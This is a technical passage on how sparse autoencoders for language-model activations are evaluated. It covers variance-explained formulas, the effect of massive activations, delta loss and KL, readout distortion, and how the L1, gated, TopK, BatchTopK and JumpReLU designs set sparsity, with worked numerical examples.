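After this step every activation has length 1, which stops long activations from counting more than short ones. Suppose that 100 and 1 in the two-token example are the squared lengths of the activations. Rescaling turns the errors of 5 and 0.5 into 0.05 and 0.5, and the ratio of sums, measured against zero, becomes 0.55/2, or 0.275. Rescaling each token therefore has much the same effect as averaging the ratios. It also makes the task slightly easier, since the autoencoder never has to reproduce an activation's length or the average of its entries. Putting the reconstruction back into the language model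 requires taking those two numbers from the original activation.

### Very large activations

Because the standard FVU weights tokens by their squared distance from the mean, a few extreme activations can dominate it. Language models often produce such activations at the first token of a text. Suppose the first token in each 1,024-token sequence contributes as much variance as the other 1,023 combined, and the autoencoder reconstructs it perfectly. If the FVU on the other tokens is 0.30, including the first token lowers it to 0.15. The per-token version would hardly change, which is one argument in its favour.

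*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measures the effect in real models. It separates the direction along which the activations vary most, the first principal component, from all the others, which it calls content. If the first component holds a share *w* of the total variance, then

$$\mathrm{FVU} = w\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{first}} + (1-w)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}}$$

For Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33.0% of the content variance unexplained. The unexplained fraction was about 890 times as large for content variance as for total variance. Since the SAEs reproduced the first component almost exactly, these figures imply that the first component holds about 99.9% of the total variance. Across the models tested, standard SAEs with 64 active latents left between 12% and 33% of the content variance unexplained.

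Qwen is an extreme case, but it shows that a reconstruction can score 99.96% by the standard formula and still be mediocre in nearly every direction. Lieberum and colleagues exclude padding, start and end tokens from both training and evaluation. This removes outliers on those tokens but not on ordinary ones, so the FVU without the first component is also worth reporting.

### Constant errors

Some papers put the variance of the error in the numerator instead of its mean square. The two are related by

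$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 = \sum_j \mathrm{Var}(x_j-\hat{x}_j) + \lVert\,\mathbb{E}[x-\hat{x}]\,\rVert_2^2$$

The last term is the squared length of the average error. It is zero if the errors cancel out over the data, and positive if the reconstructions are biased in some direction. In the baseline example, where the MSE is 4, an average error of squared length 1 leaves an error variance of 3. The FVU is then 0.15 by the variance formula and 0.20 by the standard one. A reconstruction that misses every activation by the same vector explains 100% of the variance by the variance formula, however long that vector is.

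*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the variance of the error, and SynthSAEBench uses the mean square. The choice should matter little on text like the training data, because training can remove a constant error by adjusting the decoder's offset. It could matter more on a different kind of text or with a modified model.

### Definitions in use

Yao, Zhang and Du (2025), in *AdaptiveK*, introduced an autoencoder that uses more latents on more complex texts. They compared it with seven other designs on MSE, variance explained and cosine similarity. Their printed formula for the fraction of variance explained, Var(x − x̂)/Var(x), is actually the unexplained fraction, since a perfect reconstruction would score 0. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability* (2025) gives the same ratio and correctly labels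 it the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU).

Yao and colleagues say that their plots show one minus this ratio and that lower is better. If both were literally true, the worst reconstructions would score best. The plots are labelled "unexplained variance", so most likely the printed formula is missing a "1 −" and the plots are right.

| Source | Name of the score | Calculation | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
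| Gao and colleagues | Normalised MSE | Rescale each activation, then divide the MSE by the error of predicting the mean | Contexts of 64 tokens |
| Lieberum and colleagues | FVU | Divide the MSE by the error of predicting the dataset mean | 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens, without special tokens |
| Yao and colleagues | Fraction of variance explained | Var(x − x̂)/Var(x), as printed | Last token of each context |
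| SAELens and SAEBench code, as Heimersheim found it | Explained variance | One minus the error ratio for each token, averaged over tokens | 128-token contexts from OpenWebText (SAEBench) |

The choice of tokens can affect the normalised error as much as the formula does. Yao and colleagues use only the last token of each context, so they measure variance among last tokens, which may differ from the variance among all tokens. They also give the context length as 1,024 tokens in one place and 2,048 in another.

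### What a paper needs to state

To reproduce a reported score, a reader needs the full formula, including whether it divides before or after averaging over tokens, which mean it uses as the baseline, and whether the numerator is a mean square or a variance. The paper should also specify any rescaling of individual activations, the evaluation text, the context length, the number of tokens and the types of token excluded. Lieberum and colleagues supply most of this, but they evaluated on text from the same distribution as Gemma's pretraining data, which is not public.

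Benchmark code can change, so a reader needs to know the code version as well as the benchmark's name to tell which formula produced a score. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026), for example, describes SAEBench's explained variance as using the variance over tokens, which suggests the standard formula rather than the per-token average that Heimersheim found.

It also helps to publish the MSE, the mean squared length of the activations and the squared length of their mean (4, 100 and 80 in the baseline example). Readers can then calculate the variance explained against either baseline. They cannot calculate the per-token average from these numbers, so a paper that uses it should also report the standard FVU.

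## What a low reconstruction error can hide

Even with the right formula and baseline, the FVU averages over tokens and directions, so an autoencoder can score well while completely missing something rare or small.

### The price of a rare feature

Suppose each activation is a sum of features whose directions are at right angles to one another. Feature *i* is present on a share $p_i$ of tokens, and its average squared size on those tokens is $s_i^2$. If a dictionary has no latent for this feature but reconstructs all the others perfectly, then

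$$\mathrm{MSE} = p_i\, s_i^2$$

Squared error weights a feature by how often it fires times its squared size. Losing a feature that fires on 1 token in 10,000 with a squared size of 10 adds 0.001 to the MSE. If the total variance is 20, this lowers the variance explained by 0.005 percentage points, which is too small to see on a frontier plot. Losing a thousand such features lowers it by 5 percentage points.

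Missing a single feature that fires on one token in ten also adds 5% to the error, as much as missing the thousand rare features of the same size. L0 doesn't separate the two cases either, since representing either one adds 0.1 to it. But the rare features take up a thousand latents and the common one takes up only one, so an autoencoder with limited width reduces its error most by using its latents for common features.

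*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) tested how many known features autoencoders recover from artificial data. The 100-dimensional activations were built from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 present at a time. All features had the same range of sizes, but their frequencies ran from about 1 in 16 to about 1 in 300,000, so the rarer half supplied less than 1% of the variance. Four autoencoder designs, trained with the correct width and L0, each explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

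Frequency is only part of the explanation. When Korznikov and colleagues made all features equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but the other three designs still recovered almost none, even though they explained about 67% of the variance. One of these, BatchTopK, which keeps an average of *k* latents per token over a batch, closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 features. An autoencoder can evidently also reach a fairly low error by mixing features.

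### Equal errors that preserve different information

Two dictionaries can have the same MSE and the same L0 even if each lacks a different thousand rare features. Someone who wants to detect a feature missing from the first dictionary has to use the second, but can't tell this from a plot of MSE against L0.

Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that the same problem can arise even when neither reconstruction leaves a feature out. The proof concerns linear readouts, which are weighted sums of an activation's entries that predict some quantity, such as whether a text is in French. Let the rows of a matrix *X* be the activations of *n* tokens, and let *y* be the values to predict. Ridge regression fits the readout by minimising the average squared error of the predictions plus a penalty, with weight ρ, on the squared length of the readout's weights. Its predictions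 are

$$K_X\, y, \qquad K_X = X\,(X^\top X + n\rho I)^{-1} X^\top$$

We can check whether a reconstruction preserves the readout by fitting a new readout to the reconstructed activations and comparing its predictions with the original's. The readout distortion for the target $y$ is the squared distance between the two sets of predictions, $\lVert K_X y - K_{\hat{X}}\, y\rVert_2^2$.

Deshpande's construction has two tokens, two dimensions and a dictionary with one direction along each axis. Target A is 1 on the first token and 0 on the second, and target B is the reverse. With ρ = 0.5, the numbers are as follows:

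| | Original | Reconstruction 1 | Reconstruction 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | (1, 0) | (1.5, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Second token | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1.5) |
| Total squared error | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| L0 | n/a | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction of A on the first token | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Prediction of B on the second token | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The first reconstruction preserves the readout for B but distorts the one for A by 0.037, and the second does the opposite. They have the same MSE and L0, so which one is better depends only on the choice of target.

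Distortion here means any departure from the original prediction. In the table, the distorted predictions are closer to the target value of 1 because the penalty keeps the original ones low. But an error of the same size in the other direction, with 0.5 in place of 1.5, would lower the prediction from 0.50 to 0.20. The distortion disappears as the penalty ρ approaches zero, because the refitted readout can then undo any stretching by changing its weights.

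Deshpande then trained autoencoders to preserve readouts by adding a term to their loss. This term refits readouts for random targets on the original and reconstructed activations and penalises the difference in their predictions. In short trial runs on 25 million tokens, Deshpande looked for the smallest weight on this term that reduced readout distortion by at least 10% while keeping the normalised error within 1% of an ordinary autoencoder's.

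The main experiment used that weight on activations from block 8 of GPT-2 Small. Deshpande trained three pairs of BatchTopK autoencoders on 100 million tokens, with 16,384 latents and a target L0 of 32. The two autoencoders in each pair had the same starting weights and saw the same tokens in the same order, but only one used the extra term. On held-out activations, the extra term reduced readout distortion by 10.6%, 11.4% and 10.8% in the three pairs. The normalised error also fell, by 0.06% to 0.31%, and L0 was about 31 for all six autoencoders.

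On a frontier plot, the two members of each pair would be almost on top of each other, but the new autoencoders did not preserve every readout better. Of the random targets that Deshpande tried, the new autoencoder was clearly better for 67–69%, the ordinary one was clearly better for 9–10%, and the rest were too close to call. As in the two-dimensional example, which autoencoder was better depended on the readout, but in this real language model the new one was clearly better on average.

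The evidence comes from one layer of one small model, and Deshpande notes that three pairs cannot show how general the effect is. The random targets are also not meaningful concepts. When Deshpande tested real concepts on one pair trained on Pythia-160M, probes limited to five latents did very slightly worse with the new autoencoder, so the extra term did not gather concepts into fewer latents. The experiment shows that the plot can miss a difference of about 11% in what a reconstruction preserves, but it does not show that the new dictionaries are easier to interpret.

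### Delta loss and loss recovered

A researcher can refit a readout to suit the reconstructions, but the later layers of the language model have fixed weights. What matters to them is the direction of the error as well as its length. Write $e = \hat{x} - x$ for a small error. The model's prediction loss then changes by roughly

$$g^\top e + \tfrac{1}{2}\, e^\top H e$$

where *g* is the slope of the loss with respect to the activation and *H* is its curvature. MSE is the average of $e^\top e$, which treats all directions alike. An error along a direction that later layers ignore costs nothing, while one of the same length along a direction they depend on can change the next word.

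Researchers measure this cost directly by running the language model with the reconstructions in place of the activations. Let CE(*z*) be the model's cross-entropy loss, the average negative log-probability it gives to the actual next token, when *z* replaces the activation. The two standard scores are

$$\text{delta loss} = \mathrm{CE}(\hat{x}) - \mathrm{CE}(x)$$

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{CE}(\hat{x}) - \mathrm{CE}(x)}{\mathrm{CE}(0) - \mathrm{CE}(x)}$$

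Loss recovered is 100% for a perfect reconstruction and 0% for one that does no better than setting the activation to zero. How demanding this baseline is depends heavily on the site. Rajamanoharan and colleagues published the losses needed to work this out for layer 20 of Gemma-7B, where the normal loss is 2.543:

| Site | Loss with activations set to zero | Loss recovered at a delta loss of 0.1 |
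|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 19.589 | 99.4% |
| MLP output | 2.688 | 31% |
| Attention output | 2.573 | −233% |

The same damage to the model's predictions looks negligible in the first row and severe in the last. Setting the residual stream to zero destroys the model's predictions, so almost any reconstruction recovers most of the loss. Rajamanoharan and colleagues consider the mean activation a better baseline than zero, and suggest reporting delta loss because it is comparable across sites. At a single site, each score is a linear function of the others, so the choice of score changes only the axis labels. Baselines still vary between papers. *SharedSAE* (2026) uses the mean, and *Aligned Training* (2026) uses zero.

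The best-known example of a score that understates the damage to a model comes from GPT-4. Gao and colleagues inserted the reconstructions of an autoencoder with 16 million latents into the model and recovered 98.2% of the loss. But the resulting loss was only as good as that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. They prefer the compute comparison because it measures the damage in units that are meaningful outside the experiment.

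Delta loss can also hide a missing rare feature, because it is an average over tokens. If losing a feature raises the loss by 1 on the tokens where it is present, and it is present on 1 token in 10,000, delta loss rises by only 0.0001.

Delta loss can also be negative. In *ScopeSAE* (2026), replacing activations with their reconstructions lowered the prediction loss by about 0.2. The paper presents this as a new effect, but Rajamanoharan and colleagues had already reported loss recovered above 100% at one site in Gemma-7B. They traced it to a difference between their text and the model's pretraining data. At that site, even replacing every activation with the mean activation reduced the loss. A reconstruction that improves the model's predictions has still changed them, so a lower delta loss does not always mean a more faithful reconstruction.

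The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence avoids this problem. It compares the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens before and after the replacement:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_{t} p(t)\,\log\frac{p(t)}{\hat{p}(t)}$$

Here $p(t)$ is the original probability of token *t*, and $\hat{p}(t)$ is its probability after the replacement. Delta loss averages the same log-ratio over the tokens that actually come next in the text, so higher probabilities on some tokens can offset lower probabilities on others. KL weights the tokens by the original model's probabilities, so it is never negative and is zero only if the predictions are unchanged. SharedSAE reports KL alongside loss recovered.

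Even a lower KL can hide damage to a particular skill. In Deshpande's three pairs, the readout-preserving autoencoders had 1.0–2.6% lower KL on web text than the ordinary ones. But GPT-2 was 0.9–2.4 percentage points less accurate at choosing the right name to complete a sentence when it used the readout-preserving autoencoders' reconstructions.

### How far apart distance and damage can be

In 2024, Gao and colleagues compared several activation functions on GPT-2 Small at an L0 of 128. At the same MSE, TopK reconstructions harmed the model's predictions less than those of ReLU, gated and other autoencoders. Two designs can therefore have the same L0 and MSE even though one harms predictions more. Shrinkage might account for some of ReLU's disadvantage, but it can't explain much of the gap between TopK and the gated design, which was built to avoid shrinkage.

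The effect of a given FVU on loss also depends on the site. In Gemma Scope, FVU was similar at every kind of site, but Lieberum and colleagues found a consistently higher delta loss in the residual stream. They suggest that this is because a single layer's output is usually a small part of the stream. For example, if an MLP output has 1% of the residual stream's variance, an FVU of 0.2 there creates an error equal to 0.2% of the stream's variance, while the same FVU in the stream itself creates an error of 20%.

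Another way to isolate the effect of direction is to compare the reconstruction with a random point at the same distance from the activation, so that both have the same squared error. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) confirmed an earlier finding that the reconstruction changes the model's predictions significantly more than a point in a uniformly random direction. Some of this gap may come from the choice of baseline, because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and a uniformly random step mostly ignores this. When the random directions followed the pattern of variation in real activations, the gap generally narrowed, and at layer 6 it nearly vanished. Results at other layers varied a lot. The more realistic baseline therefore explains much of the gap but perhaps not all of it, so autoencoders may still make unusually harmful errors.

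*Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a linear function of the activation can predict about half of the error vector. Some of what an autoencoder misses is therefore systematic rather than random noise, and a small adjustment might recover it.

Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, tried such an adjustment by training autoencoders for Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B on MSE as usual, then on a mixture of MSE and KL for a final 25 million tokens, a few per cent of a typical training run. This reduced delta loss by 20–50%. A rank-2 correction to the autoencoder's weights, which can change very little, captured more than half of the benefit. Much of the damage therefore seems to come from a simple error that training on MSE doesn't correct.

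This complicates rankings by delta loss, because a short final stage of training can move an autoencoder well ahead of its rivals even if its dictionary has barely changed. In Karvonen's other tests, some scores rose and others fell, so the lower delta loss did not reliably mean more useful latents.

The largest gaps may occur where a few extreme activations dominate the variance. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* tested a remedy that removes the first principal component before training and adds it back to the reconstruction afterwards. For Qwen-2.5-7B, this reduced the error on the remaining variance by 33.9%. Since that remainder is about 0.1% of the total, the standard variance explained would rise only from 99.96% to about 99.98%. Across the models tested, the remedy reduced delta loss by up to 44% with the same number of active latents. The comparison slightly favours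 the new method, which also uses one extra number per token for the removed component, but on Qwen, using one fewer latent to compensate kept over 99% of the improvement in reconstruction.

### The case for squared error

MSE remains the usual training objective largely because it takes little compute. A researcher can run the language model once, only up to the layer of interest, and use the stored activations to train many autoencoders. Training on KL needs a complete forward pass through the model and a backward pass at every step. Karvonen estimates that, for six autoencoders at a middle layer, obtaining the activations for KL training could take up to 48 times as much compute as for MSE training. This is a good reason to train on MSE, but a weaker reason to rank by it, since measuring the delta loss of a finished autoencoder takes only a modest number of forward passes.

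MSE also requires no labels and no choice of task. Delta loss reflects only what helps predict the next token on the evaluation text, and readout distortion depends on which targets the researcher includes. MSE weights features by frequency and size, which is also a choice, but the weighting rule is the same for every researcher. If MSE reaches zero, every readout and every prediction is preserved.

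The alternatives seem to need MSE alongside them. Karvonen notes that training on KL alone tends to worsen reconstruction, because different activations can lead the model to the same prediction. An autoencoder could then get the output right while misrepresenting the layer it is meant to describe. Readout distortion has a similar gap. Deshpande proves that it stays at zero when all the activations are rotated together, although the language model's later layers could not use the rotated activations. Karvonen and Deshpande therefore both kept squared error in their training losses.

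MSE is a good guide to delta loss when little else changes. Gao and colleagues found that the two follow a clean power law when the design and L0 stay fixed and only the width varies. The relationship does not always hold when L0 changes. When they let trained TopK autoencoders use far more active latents than in training, the MSE became substantially worse, but the effect on the model's predictions was milder.

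## How L1, gated, TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders set their sparsity

The researcher sets L0 directly in some autoencoders, but in others L0 depends on the weight of a penalty, and the researcher learns the value of L0 only after training. The designs share the same kind of decoder but differ in how they turn the encoder's scores into strengths and in the loss that trains this step.

An example with five latents and two tokens shows how these methods differ. Token A contains one feature and token B contains three, so the true average L0 is 2.

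| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 | Latent 4 | Latent 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token A, true strength | 6.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Token A, score | 6.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.2 | −1.0 |
| Token B, true strength | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Token B, score | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | −0.6 |

The scores, which papers call pre-activations, are the encoder's output before any activation function. Here they are correct for every feature present, but three other scores are false positives: 0.8 and 0.5 on token A, and 0.5 on token B. To keep the arithmetic simple, the decoder's directions have length one and are at right angles to each other, and its offset is zero.

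### ReLU with an L1 penalty

ReLU keeps every positive score, so it gives (6.0, 0.8, 0.5, 0, 0) on token A and (4.0, 3.0, 2.0, 0.5, 0) on token B. L0 averages 3.5 over the two tokens, and the penalty has to remove the false positives.

The L1 penalty stands in for L0 because it has a slope that gradient descent can follow, which a count lacks. Lowering any positive strength by 0.1 lowers the penalty by 0.1λ, so the penalty pushes all positive strengths down at the same rate. The weak ones reach zero first, but the strong ones are still pushed down. Removing both false positives from token A lowers the L1 norm by 1.3. Lowering the correct strength from 6.0 to 4.7 lowers the norm by the same amount but leaves L0 unchanged.

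This is the cause of shrinkage. For a single feature of true strength *g*, the loss is $(g-f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is lowest at

$$f = g - \frac{\lambda}{2}$$

Every strength ends up too low by the same constant, and features weaker than that constant disappear. *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* (Wright and Sharkey, 2024) derived the same result for a loss that averages the squared error over the *d* entries of the activation, where the constant is λ*d*/2. Wright and Sharkey trained autoencoders on Pythia-70M's 512-entry activations with a λ of 0.002. By their formula, each strength would be about 0.5 too low.

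In the example, a λ of 1.6 makes the constant 0.8. The encoder can apply it by lowering each latent's bias by 0.8, which gives (5.2, 0, 0, 0, 0) and (3.2, 2.2, 1.2, 0, 0). L0 is now 2, but all four surviving strengths are too low. Rajamanoharan and colleagues use a similar picture in *Jumping Ahead* to show the weakness of ReLU, which is that a bias low enough to block false positives also lowers the true strengths.

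### Measuring shrinkage

The paper that introduced gated autoencoders measures shrinkage by the relative reconstruction bias:

$$\gamma = \arg\min_{\gamma'}\ \mathbb{E}\left\lVert \frac{\hat{x}}{\gamma'} - x \right\rVert_2^2 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\hat{x}\rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,[\hat{x}\cdot x]}$$

Multiplying every reconstruction by 1/γ gives the lowest error that any single factor can achieve. An unbiased autoencoder has γ = 1, and shrinkage makes γ smaller. In the example, the squared lengths of the two reconstructions add up to 43.56, and the dot products of the reconstructions with the true activations add up to 53.0, so γ = 43.56 / 53.0 = 0.82. Multiplying both reconstructions by 1.22 would reduce the total squared error from 2.56 to 0.51. Some error remains because the penalty subtracted a constant from each strength, which no single factor can undo.

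An imperfect reconstruction should be shorter than the original even when it is unbiased, so comparing the lengths of *x̂* and *x* doesn't show whether the reconstruction is biased. When reconstructions are unbiased (γ = 1), their mean squared length equals the activations' mean squared length minus the MSE. For example, if the MSE is 20% of the activations' mean squared length, the reconstructions' mean squared length is 80% of it.

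In a small one-layer language model, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that γ was below 1 for L1 autoencoders and fell further as λ rose. Gao and colleagues tested for shrinkage by keeping the decoder and the set of active latents fixed and searching for the strengths that gave the lowest error. The best strengths tended to be higher than the encoder's for ReLU autoencoders, as expected under shrinkage, but not for TopK autoencoders.

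Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze the directions of an L1 autoencoder and learned a new scale and offset for each latent. This removed the shrinkage but improved the reconstructions only a little, which suggests that the L1 penalty had led to worse directions as well as shrinkage.

### Direction lengths and the effect of λ

To stop training from lowering the L1 penalty by stretching the decoder's directions, the 2023 papers fixed every direction's length at one. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) instead put the length into the penalty:

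$$\lambda \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i\rVert_2$$

A strength of 3 on a direction of length 2 now incurs the same penalty as a strength of 6 on a direction of length 1, so lengthening a direction no longer lowers the penalty. After training, Anthropic divides each direction by its length and multiplies the matching encoder weights and bias by that length, which gives the same reconstructions with directions of length one. The team believed the new penalty was its most important change since 2023. It does not prevent shrinkage, which the team still listed as a problem.

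With either remedy, λ moves L0 only indirectly. Anthropic published the following values of L0 for dictionaries of 131,072 latents, after scaling the activations so that λ would mean the same thing in models of different sizes:

| λ | One-layer model, MLP | Four-layer model, MLP | Four-layer model, residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 264 | 82 |
| 5 | 39 | 70 | 33 |
| 10 | 20 | 26 | 9 |

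The same λ of 5 gives an L0 of 33 at one site and 70 at another. In some cases, halving the number of latents and training for twice as long lowered L0 by 30% but changed the MSE and the L1 norm by less than 1%. L0 can change this much while the loss hardly changes because L0 does not appear in the loss, and two solutions with equal L1 norms can have very different numbers of weak activations.

### Gated autoencoders

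An encoder has to decide which latents are active and estimate how strong they are. The L1 penalty is useful for the decision but biases the estimate. A gated autoencoder therefore computes two scores per latent:

$$\pi_{\text{gate}} = W_{\text{gate}}(x-b_{\text{dec}})+b_{\text{gate}} \qquad \pi_{\text{mag}} = W_{\text{mag}}(x-b_{\text{dec}})+b_{\text{mag}}$$

$$f_i(x) = \begin{cases}\mathrm{ReLU}(\pi_{\text{mag},i}) & \text{if } \pi_{\text{gate},i} > 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

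The gate score switches the latent on or off, and the magnitude score sets its strength. Suppose the scores in the example are magnitude scores, and each gate score is 1 lower than its magnitude score. The gate scores are then (5.0, −0.2, −0.5, −1.2, −2.0) on token A and (3.0, 2.0, 1.0, −0.5, −1.6) on token B. The gates block all three false positives, and the output has the correct strengths, (6.0, 0, 0, 0, 0) on token A and (4.0, 3.0, 2.0, 0, 0) on token B.

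Training the gate is harder, because switching on or off is a jump and gives gradient descent no slope. The loss gets around this with two extra terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\lVert\mathrm{ReLU}(\pi_{\text{gate}})\rVert_1 + \lVert x-\hat{x}_{\text{frozen}}(\mathrm{ReLU}(\pi_{\text{gate}}))\rVert_2^2$$

The middle term is an L1 penalty on the positive gate scores. Alone, it would close every gate, because the gates get no gradient from the main reconstruction. The last term, the auxiliary loss, counters this by penalizing poor reconstruction when the decoder uses the positive gate scores as feature strengths. The gate scores still shrink, and in the example they are 1 too low for every feature present, as a λ of 2 would produce. This doesn't affect the feature strengths in the final reconstruction, which come from the magnitude scores.

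The auxiliary loss uses a frozen copy of the decoder, so the shrunken gate scores do not affect the decoder's directions. When Rajamanoharan and colleagues let this loss train the decoder too, reconstructions got worse. Running the decoder twice increases the compute for each training step by 50%, but γ was close to 1 in both models where they report it.

Two full encoder matrices would also add many parameters. The paper avoids this by setting each row of $W_{\text{mag}}$ to the corresponding row of $W_{\text{gate}}$ times a positive scalar $\rho_i$, so each latent needs only two extra parameters. Fully separate matrices gave slightly worse results.

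This sharing, or tying, of weights makes the gate equivalent to a threshold. Write *w* for the latent's row of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and leave out $b_{\text{dec}}$. The gate opens when $w\cdot x > -b_{\text{gate}}$. Multiplying both sides by ρ and adding $b_{\text{mag}}$ turns the left side into the magnitude score:

$$\pi_{\text{mag}} > b_{\text{mag}} - \rho\, b_{\text{gate}} = \theta$$

In the example, ρ is 1 and the biases differ by 1, so θ is 1. A tied gated encoder therefore keeps a positive score unchanged if it is above θ and sets it to zero otherwise. JumpReLU autoencoders use the same function but train the threshold with a different loss.

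### TopK

A TopK autoencoder keeps the *k* highest scores on each token and sets the rest to zero. The researcher chooses *k*, so L0 is known before training and the loss needs no sparsity penalty. This avoids the shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes.

With *k* = 2, TopK gives (6.0, 0.8, 0, 0, 0) on token A and (4.0, 3.0, 0, 0, 0) on token B in the example. Token A has only one feature, so TopK also keeps a false positive. Token B has three, so TopK drops the weakest. Moving one place from A to B would reduce the total squared error by 4.64 and keep the average at 2 active features per token. Despite this limitation, TopK had a better frontier than L1 autoencoders in Gao and colleagues' tests.

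*k* is an upper limit on the number of active latents, because Gao and colleagues also apply a ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero. With *k* = 4, only three latents would be active on token A, whose fourth-highest score is negative. In practice, fewer than *k* latents are rarely active, because the *k* highest of many thousands of scores are almost always positive.

The main loss gives no gradient to latents outside the top *k*, so a latent that never ranks high enough may never learn to. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents were dead without countermeasures. Their auxiliary loss, AuxK, trains dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the active ones. It counts a latent as dead if it has not fired for a set number of tokens, typically 10 million, and trains only the highest-scoring dead latents, usually 512. AuxK typically has a weight of 1/32 and adds about 10% to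 the compute. AuxK and initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder together kept dead latents to 7% in their 16-million-latent autoencoder.

TopK is also equivalent to a threshold, but the threshold changes from token to token. In the example, any threshold between 0.5 and 0.8 gives the same output as TopK on token A, as does any threshold between 2.0 and 3.0 on token B.

### BatchTopK

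*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) applies the sparsity limit to the whole batch rather than to each token. In a batch of *n* tokens, the autoencoder keeps the *n* × *k* highest scores, whichever tokens they belong to. With two tokens and *k* = 2, it keeps the four highest of the ten scores: 6.0, 4.0, 3.0 and 2.0. The outputs are (6.0, 0, 0, 0, 0) and (4.0, 3.0, 2.0, 0, 0), which match the true strengths. The loss is the same as for TopK.

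*Priors in Time* (2025) describes the difference between TopK and BatchTopK using Lagrange multipliers, which set the penalty for each active latent. BatchTopK has one multiplier for the whole batch, whereas TopK has a separate one for each token. BatchTopK therefore keeps the highest-scoring latents across all tokens in the batch, so easy tokens use fewer latents than hard ones.

Bussmann and colleagues trained on batches of 4,096 tokens, so at *k* = 32 the autoencoder kept 131,072 activations per batch. In one autoencoder, the number of active latents ranged from one on some tokens to more than 80 on others. Very few were active on the marker at the start of a text, which carries little information. The average number per token need not be a whole number. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained one autoencoder with an L0 of 1.8, so it kept 900 activations in each batch of 500.

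Sharing has an awkward side effect, because whether a latent fires on one token depends on the other tokens in the batch. After training, Bussmann and colleagues therefore replace the ranking with a single threshold for all latents and tokens. They record the lowest surviving score in each of several batches and take the average:

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{\text{batches}}\left[\min\{f_i(x) : f_i(x) > 0\}\right]$$

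The lowest surviving score in the example is 2.0. If two other batches gave 1.4 and 1.7, θ would be the average of the three, 1.7. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still defines BatchTopK with this conversion. Once the threshold is in place, the average L0 is no longer held at exactly *k*, and it could differ noticeably on text unlike the training data.

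A single threshold also doesn't account for differences between latents. A score of 0.9 may reflect noise for one latent and a real feature for another. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect this is why, at some settings, some latents in a BatchTopK autoencoder seem to fire too often and others too rarely.

### JumpReLU

A JumpReLU autoencoder learns a threshold for each latent and trains it with a penalty on the number of active latents:

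$$f_i(x) = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z_i > \theta_i\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad\qquad \mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\lVert f(x)\rVert_0$$

Here $z_i$ is the latent's score. In the example, thresholds of 1.0 for latent 2 and 0.7 for the others give (6.0, 0, 0, 0, 0) and (4.0, 3.0, 2.0, 0, 0). A score of 0.9 would pass the threshold for latent 3 but not for latent 2, which would be impossible with a single global threshold. The penalty is the same for a strength of 6.0 as for 0.8, so it doesn't push either strength down.

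The thresholds are hard to learn. Raising $\theta_2$ from 1.00 to 1.01 changes nothing on tokens A and B, because neither has a score between those values. The slope of the loss with respect to the threshold is zero on almost every token, and on the rest the loss jumps.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues solved this by considering the average loss over all tokens, which does change smoothly. When a threshold rises slightly, a small share of tokens have scores in the gap, and the latent switches off on those tokens. Each one saves λ and changes the squared error. The slope of the average loss is therefore

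$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial\theta_i} = \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[I_i(x)\,\big|\,z_i=\theta_i\big]-\lambda\Big)\,p_i(\theta_i) \qquad\qquad I_i(x) = 2\,\theta_i\, d_i\cdot(x-\hat{x})$$

The density $p_i(\theta_i)$ measures how common scores are near the threshold, and the average of $I_i$ is the error added by switching off a latent right at its threshold. Training moves the threshold until this added error equals λ. In the example's simple geometry, switching off a latent whose correct strength is θ adds θ² to the error, so the threshold would settle at √λ if the scores were accurate.

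A batch contains almost no scores exactly at the threshold, so the slope has to be estimated from scores near it. Kernel density estimation does this by counting the scores inside a window of width ε around the threshold. Applied to the slope, it gives

$$\frac{1}{N\varepsilon}\sum_{\alpha=1}^{N}\big(I_i(x_\alpha)-\lambda\big)\,K\!\left(\frac{z_i(x_\alpha)-\theta_i}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

where *N* is the number of tokens in the batch. The kernel *K* is 1 for scores inside the window and 0 for all others.

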